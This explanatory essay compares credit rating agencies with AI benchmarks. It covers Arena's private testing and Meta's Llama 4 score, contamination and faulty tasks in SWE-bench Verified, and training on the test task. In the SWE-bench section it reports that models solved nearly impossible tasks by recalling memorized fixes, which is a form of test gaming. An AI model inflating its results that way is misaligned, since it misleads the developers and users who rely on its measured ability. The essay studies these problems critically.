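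Bernstein and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the first bond ratings, which John Moody published in 1909, before any regulation used them. Moody relied mostly on public data, but when he rated a railroad worse than its bond prices implied, the yield on its bonds rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points, or about 3 to 5 percent of the average yield. Investors seem to have found a simple grade useful even when they could have worked it out themselves.

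The effects go beyond prices. Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, found that companies whose grades improved in 1982 borrowed more cheaply, issued more debt and invested more than those whose grades worsened. In 2010, Moody's moved American local governments onto its global scale. This raised the ratings of more than 18,000 of them without any change in their credit risk, according to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, found that the upgraded governments spent more, and estimated that each extra dollar raised local incomes by $1.90.

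Moody's had discussed the change publicly since 2002 and had published the conversion rules in advance, so the upgrades contained little new information. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* therefore interprets the market's reaction as fixation on the grade. If so, the upgrades led to real spending because investors mistook a change of scale for a change in risk.

It is less clear whether an upgrade leads to another upgrade. Cheaper borrowing makes default less likely, but the upgraded companies also took on more debt, which makes default more likely. The loop strength k could therefore be positive or negative, depending on how much a company borrows and what it does with the money.

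### From paying readers to paying borrowers

Moody sold his 1909 ratings to investors in a book. The railroads he rated didn't pay for them, and he didn't need their permission. In the 1970s, agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

The change gave borrowers more control over what reached the public. Moody's and S&P both sell confidential preliminary ratings, and a borrower who dislikes the result can decide not to get a public one, as Gibert (2020) explains in *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings*. Moody's charged €75,000 for a preliminary rating in 2001. In effect, the borrower opts in to disclosure and pays the rater a fee.

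The best-known criticism of this arrangement is that it encourages rating shopping, in which a borrower gets opinions from several agencies and publishes the most favourable. Fulghieri and colleagues summarise the main theories. In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model, every agency is honest, but published ratings are still too high because borrowers choose which ones to publish and investors don't fully allow for it. Later sections show the same effect with AI test scores. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's (2012) model, the agencies themselves inflate ratings, which is profitable if enough investors take ratings at face value.

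Both theories depend on investors being somewhat naive. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2012) show that shopping does no harm if investors are fully rational, because they can discount the ratings they see and treat missing ones with suspicion. The harm from shopping therefore depends on how naive investors are and whether they know how many ratings a borrower obtained.

### Why ratings without consent tend to be lower

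Agencies also publish unsolicited ratings, which the borrower did not request or pay for. Fulghieri and colleagues found that these made up about 10 percent of S&P's ratings between 2004 and 2011. Most studies find that unsolicited ratings are lower on average than solicited ones. Using S&P data for 1996 to 2016, Gibert found a gap among financial companies of 2.8 points on a scale from 0 to 21, roughly the difference between BBB+ and BB+.

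One explanation is selection. Strong borrowers expect good ratings and ask for them, while weak ones don't ask but may be rated anyway. *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* supports this explanation. It found that companies with solicited ratings were more profitable and had less debt. If this explanation is right, both kinds of rating could be accurate.

A less innocent explanation is that agencies give low ratings to pressure companies that refuse to pay. In 1998, a Moody's official told the German insurer Hannover Re that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade, according to the insurer's former finance chief. Hannover refused. Moody's rated it anyway and downgraded it repeatedly while still trying to sell it a rating. A three-notch cut in March 2003 set off a 10 percent fall in Hannover's share price, although the two agencies it did pay continued to rate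 it highly. The US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into Moody's unsolicited ratings in 1996 but dropped it three years later.

If agencies punish companies that don't pay by giving them lower grades, those companies should default less often than paying companies with the same grade. Gan (2004) found no significant difference in later performance, which favours selection, meaning that weaker companies choose not to pay. But Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010) found fewer defaults among non-US banks with unsolicited ratings, which is consistent with punishment.

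Caution could also explain the fewer defaults, because an agency that can't see a company's private accounts may give it a lower grade. Van Roy compared banks with similar observable characteristics and found that unsolicited ratings were still lower. This didn't seem to be because better banks chose to request ratings. The gap depended on how much the banks disclosed to the public, which suggests that missing information was responsible. But agencies might also put more pressure on banks that disclose little, so this doesn't rule out punishment.

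Government ratings are hard to explain by punishment alone. Gibert found that governments with unsolicited ratings were rated 1.15 points higher on average than those with solicited ones. In Gibert's model, weak borrowers can buy a confidential assessment and a promise that the agency won't rate them publicly unless they request it, which leaves stronger borrowers among those with unsolicited ratings. Selection can therefore make unsolicited ratings higher or lower on average than solicited ones.

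Selection and missing information probably account for most of the gap, but the data can't rule out pressure. Fulghieri and colleagues point out that a threat can work without being carried out. If strong companies pay to avoid an unfair rating, that rating never appears in the data. The remaining unsolicited ratings are low but accurate, even though the agency has used the threat to charge higher fees.

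### The check that AI ratings lack

Either of two different scores could also prove accurate for the same AI developer, if publishing the high one would attract enough investment to make it true and publishing the low one would not. But this requires k to reach 1 somewhere, and the estimate for law school applicants was only about 0.07.

A more important difference is how errors are discovered. A bond eventually pays or defaults, and anyone can compare the results with the ratings. If an agency gives each company in a group a 2 percent risk of default, about 2 in 100 should default. One default may be bad luck, and a downgrade can contribute to the outcome it predicts, as AIG shows. But over many bonds, an agency that inflates its ratings will have a poor record. In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, this threat to the agency's reputation limits rating inflation.

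No single later event shows whether an AI system deserved its benchmark score. Evaluators can test the system on new tasks or study how it performs in use, but someone has to choose those tasks and decide what counts as success. Developers may also replace the system before much evidence accumulates. An inflated score can therefore go unchallenged for longer than an inflated bond rating.

Differences between evaluators are also harder to interpret without a final outcome to check them against. If a developer reports 80 and an outside evaluator finds 70, the developer may have published only its best result. Or the outsider may have known less about how to get good results from the system, much as an agency without access to a bank's accounts may rate the bank too low. Researchers can compare bond ratings with later defaults, but to check an AI system's score they would have to rerun the test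 with the developer's settings, which the developer would first have to disclose.

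## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of Llama 4

An AI developer can shop for a good rating from a single evaluator, much as a company borrowing money can shop among several credit rating agencies. The developer submits several unreleased versions of a model under code names to Arena, which runs the best-known public ranking of AI models, then sees how each one scores and decides which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta was testing 27 versions shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

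Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rank when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and betting sites take wagers on which company will lead the list.

### How votes become scores

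A visitor to Arena types in a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or calls a tie. People had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026. Because visitors make up their own prompts, there is no fixed set of questions to train on, which is a large part of Arena's appeal.

Arena could simply rank models by how often they win, but a model would then benefit from meeting weak opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method also common in sports and online gaming. The method gives every model a score and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. If two models have scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that voters prefer the first is

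P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A model's expected share of the votes against a rival depends only on the gap between their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the votes, while one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4 percent, an advantage few users would notice.

A model's Arena score measures what voters like. Voters may like an answer because it is correct, or because it is long, friendly and neatly laid out. A rise in the score can therefore be a real gain in capability or one specific to Arena, as with an ordinary benchmark.

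The method also assumes that the models compete under stable conditions, which Singh and colleagues doubt. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Over the same period Arena stopped showing most of its older models to users, so their scores rest on votes about an earlier mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of all the others. Because they chose the win rates themselves, the simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it has happened on Arena.

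### Who tested in private

The study combined sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. Arena had published most of this data or shared it with developers, but its releases leave out private tests. To find those tests, the researchers ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

They attributed 27 unreleased models on the main ranking to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that work with images. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin; several of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The three months included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta's total was probably higher than usual.

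Many of the researchers had a stake in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Others came from universities such as Princeton and Stanford. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's Aya Expanse model to users less often than rival models. They disclose all this in the paper. Their stake is a reason to examine their interpretations closely, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, since they published the code names and invited developers to correct them.

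Arena rejected the charge of favouritism in a written reply. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as it had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted six for Cohere and say the company had never tested privately before that period. Both accounts could be true, because a policy open to everyone still favours developers who know how to use it and have many versions to submit.

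### The best of several tries

Even equally good versions get different scores on Arena, because each score depends on who voted and what they asked. If the resulting errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. With 27 versions the gap grows to about 2.0 standard deviations, and each extra version adds less than the one before.

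Singh and colleagues show that after n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The best of ten equally strong versions would therefore gain about 10 points by luck, and the best of 27 about 13. A rating that is 13 points too high implies that the model would win nearly 52 percent of the votes against a model that is actually its equal.

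Arena and the paper differ by only a few points on how much luck alone raises a score. Arena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 equal versions with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14, and the paper's appendix gives 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates the gain for small numbers of versions.

They disagree much more about versions that are not equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models whose true scores vary around an average of 1200, and recorded the best score as the number of versions grew. According to a summary box in the paper, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but the main text and appendix of the revised paper give a smaller effect, about 50 points for 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, points out that such results depend almost entirely on how much variation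 between versions the researchers chose to assume. It also objects that the simulation mixes up finding a version that really is better with finding one that was lucky.

How much of the top-scoring version's lead is luck depends on how much the versions' true Arena scores vary. Singh and colleagues use a standard deviation of 20 points in one example. Voting error raises the standard deviation of the observed scores to about 21 points, so the top scorer of 27 versions would land around 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that version, and only 4 would be luck.

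Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the luck disappears as new votes come in. If the chosen version is the one users prefer, its high score is accurate, even if a rival that submitted only one model ranks below it. The ranking is then a fair guide to the two models on offer, though a poor one to which developer generally builds better models. Arena's argument is weaker in two other respects. The 38-point gain is in pleasing Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other work. The luck is also greatest at launch, before the new votes arrive, when journalists and customers are paying the most attention.

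Cohere also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing only the higher score. The usual benefit is smaller than 17 points. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if those are 95 percent intervals, publishing the better of two identical models' scores gains about 6 points on average.

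A second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error again overlap slightly, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a difference in quality. Four submissions are too few to estimate a typical gain, but they show that the ranking is closely packed, with a difference of four points equal to about one place.

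### Votes as training data

Private testing also gives a developer data. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every prompt that Arena's users send to it. It receives more prompts if it has more versions on the site or if Arena shows them more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. The highest daily share of comparisons they recorded for a single model was about 34 percent each for Google and OpenAI, and 3.3 percent for Reka, a small start-up.

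One dispute about these shares was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models at 8.8 percent when the true figure was 40.9 percent. The lower figure left out models like Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. The revised paper puts such models at 29.7 percent and fully open-source ones at 8.9 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

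Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from them, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

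| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was highly specific to Arena. If human voters had judged the answers as GPT-4o did, the gain would be worth about 200 Arena points under the Bradley-Terry formula.

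Arena objected that the experiment can't establish a gain on Arena itself because no humans voted in it. In response, the paper cites a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But that figure describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained on this particular kind of prompt. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could become much better at explaining things to people without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. The experiment makes a large test-specific gain plausible, but confirming one would take human votes and some other test of helpfulness.

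This data route is the clearest example so far of a reflexive loop built into a rating system. Under the rules LMArena (2025) published that May, a model in the top ten appeared about three times as often as an ordinary one. A high score therefore brought a developer more prompts, and training on those prompts could raise its next score even if no investor or customer saw the ranking. Nobody has measured the loop strength, k, for this route.

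### What Meta submitted and what it released

Meta's launch announcement gave Llama 4 Maverick an Arena score of 1417. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it a major slight to Meta's community that the company had not released the model behind its main result.

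On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the published answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied manipulating the results.

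Luck can't account for a fall of that size. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions adds about 13 points by chance, while a drop of around 30 places would be more than 100 points at the spacing in Cohere's tests. Most of the gap must have come from Meta attaching one model's score to another model. If Meta had released the experimental version, users would at least have got the model that was scored. It is unclear how much the private testing contributed, because nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 versions scored or how closely they were related to the one in the announcement.

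Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Zuckerberg was also frustrated with Llama's progress in general, according to Windows Central's *Former chief AI scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang young and inexperienced*. He set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also paid roughly $14–15 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new group, as Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* summarised. LeCun's account is not neutral,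 because he was leaving to start his own company after having to report to Wang.

If the poor result helped prompt that spending, it was an example of negative feedback, because an embarrassing score led a rich company to invest more.

### What Arena changed

Arena revised its rules within weeks of the paper. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time, Arena marked the score as "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release. It also promised to list retired models and to publish all the votes behind the ranking so that others could reproduce it.

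Arena's current rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), are stricter in some ways. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before release now gets a "preliminary" mark until enough fresh votes arrive, however many versions the developer tried. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, as they did with Meta's Llama 4, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

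Arena did not accept the two recommendations that would have done most to stop selective publication.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private version | Only the developer gets private results |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, as far as Arena's system can cope |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No quotas |
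| Show users the models whose scores are least certain | Mostly equal rates, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena says it corrects the scores for how often it shows each model. That removes one possible bias from the ranking, but popular models still accumulate more data. Arena continues to share conversations from private tests with developers, and says it does so to help them improve their models.

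The "preliminary" mark warns readers that a score may be lucky but does not correct it. If Arena keeps the earlier votes in its calculation, an error of 13 points from 3,000 private votes will fall to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 1 point after 30,000. Arena may accept a score after as few as 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points by luck.

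### Sales to the companies it ranks

Arena became a company in April 2025, the month Llama 4 launched. In September it began selling AI developers and other businesses evaluations that analyze in detail how Arena's users respond to a model. The Next Web reported that annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue could also fall quickly.

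In January 2026 Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its value the previous May, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that it was worth $3.1 billion by October, after a round led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla.

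Like a credit rating agency, Arena has customers among the companies it ranks. Arena says it is neutral by design, a claim examined in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Developers pay for private analysis, not for a place in the public ranking, and voters don't know which model they are judging, whereas a rating agency's analysts know whose bonds they are grading. But Arena decides how many versions a customer may test, how often users see them and how much data the customer gets back. Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, before the paid service began, so they can't show whether paying customers get better treatment.

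### Consent before release

Once Arena starts testing a public model, its rules require it to finish and publish the score, and the developer cannot veto this. Before release, however, a developer can test many versions, withdraw any of them, and release the one with the best score. The other results stay private, so the developer chooses which score to publish by choosing which model to release.

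That choice almost certainly raised the published scores, but nobody outside has seen the private results, so the size of the rise is unknown.

Arena could remove the gain from luck and still let developers choose a version, by counting only votes cast after the choice was made. These votes would be independent of the ones that guided the choice, so the expected gain from luck would be zero however many versions the developer had tried. An easier remedy would be to publish the number of versions beside the score. Like investors who know how many credit ratings a borrower obtained, readers could then adjust the score themselves, subtracting about 10 points for ten versions with 3,000 votes each. Neither remedy would remove the part of the gain that comes from picking or training a model to suit Arena's voters, which would also appear in new votes from the same kind of people.

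## SWE-bench Verified and the move to hidden questions

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so its questions keep changing. SWE-bench Verified gives every AI system the same 500 programming tasks. It was the standard measure of how well AI systems write software from its release in August 2024 until OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, says its scores appear regularly in launch posts and sales decks, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Developers therefore had a strong reason to raise their scores, and the tasks and their solutions were publicly available online.

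### Real bugs, graded by running the code

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming tasks that researchers collected in 2023 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. In each case, someone reported a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a programmer fixed it and added tests to check the fix.

An AI system gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it. The other passed both times, and shows whether the system has broken something else. The system never sees the tests and must pass all of them to get credit.

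Grading by running code is less objective than it sounds, because the programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, not every possible fix. In one case the tests required a warning with exact wording that the report didn't mention. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Working with the creators of SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task. The review eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

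OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the old one. By about August 2025 the best score had reached 74.9 percent, and six months later it was 80.9 percent. Some of the rise probably came from improvements in the software that lets models search through files and run commands. GPT-4's score on an easier version of the benchmark had ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on that software.

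OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen some of the tasks already.

### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first is that many of the unsolved tasks were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. To pass one task, for example, a system had to create a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.

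That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. A system that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 percent, so the best score, 80.9 percent, was already close to the highest a system was likely to reach through skill alone.

The other reason is contamination, meaning that test material has got into a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. The three were OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks each model had memorized.

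Contamination matters most on the faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and that the project had introduced in a later version. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, though some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses.

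The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rival models' scores. But researchers outside OpenAI have found contamination too.

### How much of the score was memory

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models still solved the tasks when the code looked unfamiliar. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program did. "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". A model that understood the code should have done about as well as before.

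| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its score probably fell more than it would have on the full set.

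To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the drop on the older tasks came from lost familiarity. But GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, so the check is encouraging but not conclusive.

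A model can also be familiar with a project without having memorized the answers. Most of the drop came from the new names alone, and a human expert on Django, one of the 12 projects, would also work more slowly if everything in it were renamed. Knowing Django is useful for work on Django but little help with a company's private code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models gave the right file path up to 76 percent of the time for the benchmark's projects and up to 53 percent for others, which suggests that some of what looks like memory is good guessing.

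Comparing scores on old and new tasks gives larger gaps. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the 110 new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. In the spring of 2025, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3 percent of the new tasks in *SWE-rebench*, which continually collects tasks from GitHub. These gaps probably overstate the inflation, because the new tasks may be harder. For GPT-5.4-mini, the disguise accounts for 11.2 of the 29.5 points. The rest could come from harder tasks or from the model recalling old tasks despite the disguise.

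The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by nearly 48 points in 18 months, while the disguise lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full set by 6 to 11 points. Memorization of this kind inflated the scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If so, at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and on others the system must have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

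Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still publish their coding scores but have both added footnotes about memorization. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic went further and left out the tasks it suspected the model had memorized, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Practising the task without seeing the answers

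A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test's questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI systems that work through a computer's command line. Its researchers checked the tasks for overlap with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. This check guards against memorized answers, but a system trained on such tasks has still practised the kind of work some of the benchmarks test.

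Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, but they show that it can make one model look better than another for the wrong reason. They studied 56 language models on two benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report adding this sort of practice to a model's main training. Their formula is

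accuracy = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r.

Here C is the computing power used in training, cₑ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, α is how fast they improve after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computing power.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead almost disappeared.

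| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before extra training | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The last two rows help rule out memorized answers as the reason newer models scored higher. ARC and HellaSwag normally test which answer a model finds most likely, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had a significant lead only when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice. The newer models had become better at picking an option from a list, but did not necessarily know more.

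Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the effect themselves. They gave some of the older models extra practice, which produced leads of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and then removed those leads by training all the models equally. After the correction, the improvement since November 2023 in what a given amount of computing power could achieve was about one-sixth as large. AI also improved because developers used more computing power, a source of progress that the formula deliberately leaves out.

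Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the result in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They gave 61 models equal practice for each of 24 benchmarks, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Equal practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88 percent of the time on average, up from 76 percent. Uneven practice had therefore caused many of the disagreements between benchmarks.

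Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found the same pattern in models with extra training in mathematical reasoning. On average, these models scored 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math, the mathematics model they were built from. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one solved example and on test questions without answers, treating the model's own most common answer as correct. The lead almost vanished, although this training supplied only one correct answer, so Qwen2.5-Math must already have had most of the ability. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers. It kept its lead, which was therefore probably a real gain.

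### When practice is real progress

Practising a useful task can make a system more useful, and an employer would be glad that a programmer had practised fixing bugs. Users also have to use the model they get, so it doesn't help them that a rival could have done as well with more training. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary scores are still useful for judging how a model performs as released.

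Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers did not ban the practice, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

How useful the practice is depends on the task. Few people need an AI system to choose between four options, but many need one to fix bugs. The same sort of training could therefore produce gains that are mostly test-specific on MMLU but mostly real on SWE-bench Verified. Checking where the improvement shows up would give better evidence.

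| What an evaluator could check | If the model saw the answers | If it learned only the test's format | If it became more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| The same skill in another format | Score falls | Score falls | Score holds |
| Work for real users | Little improvement | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

Giving all models equal practice, as in the studies above, shows whether a lead was easy to gain, but not whether it was real, because even an easily gained improvement may be valuable.

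*Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the software company Cognition, reports that the company's SWE-2 model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 92.8 to 91.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. On the newer and harder Terminal-Bench 4, it lost by 27.3 to 55.8 percent. Scores on the older test were already close to the maximum, which may have hidden a real difference in ability, but the results are also consistent with SWE-2 having improved specifically on that test.

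Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported that further training aimed at general intelligence and long tasks had raised the model's coding scores, and had raised its score on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, from 12.1 to 27.3 percent. An improvement that carries over to another field looks more like a real gain, but finding and exploiting software flaws is close to programming. The evidence for a real gain would be stronger if outsiders could confirm that the training contained no similar security tasks.

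The best evidence would come from work that someone needs done. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The best system, Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8 percent of the time. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a single result can't show a trend. If Specific Labs ran older systems on the same tasks, it could see whether newer systems have improved as much on private code as on public benchmarks.

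### Why hidden questions can reward more than they test

The main remedy is a hidden test, in which the questions are secret and the scores are public. Developers can't train on the answers while the questions stay secret, but it's less clear that secrecy discourages them from practicing for the test, since they may know what kind of question to expect.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a system that does well on everything society needs, but has tasks that test only some of those needs. The developer wants a high published score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds its system, after which the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the result.

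Suppose society needs ten skills equally and an evaluator can test four. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks for those four, the developer will put all its effort into them. Truong and colleagues prove that changing the scoring formula can't solve this in general, because the formula can use only the tasks on the list. For any list, there could be a missing skill so important that the system with the best score is not the best for society.

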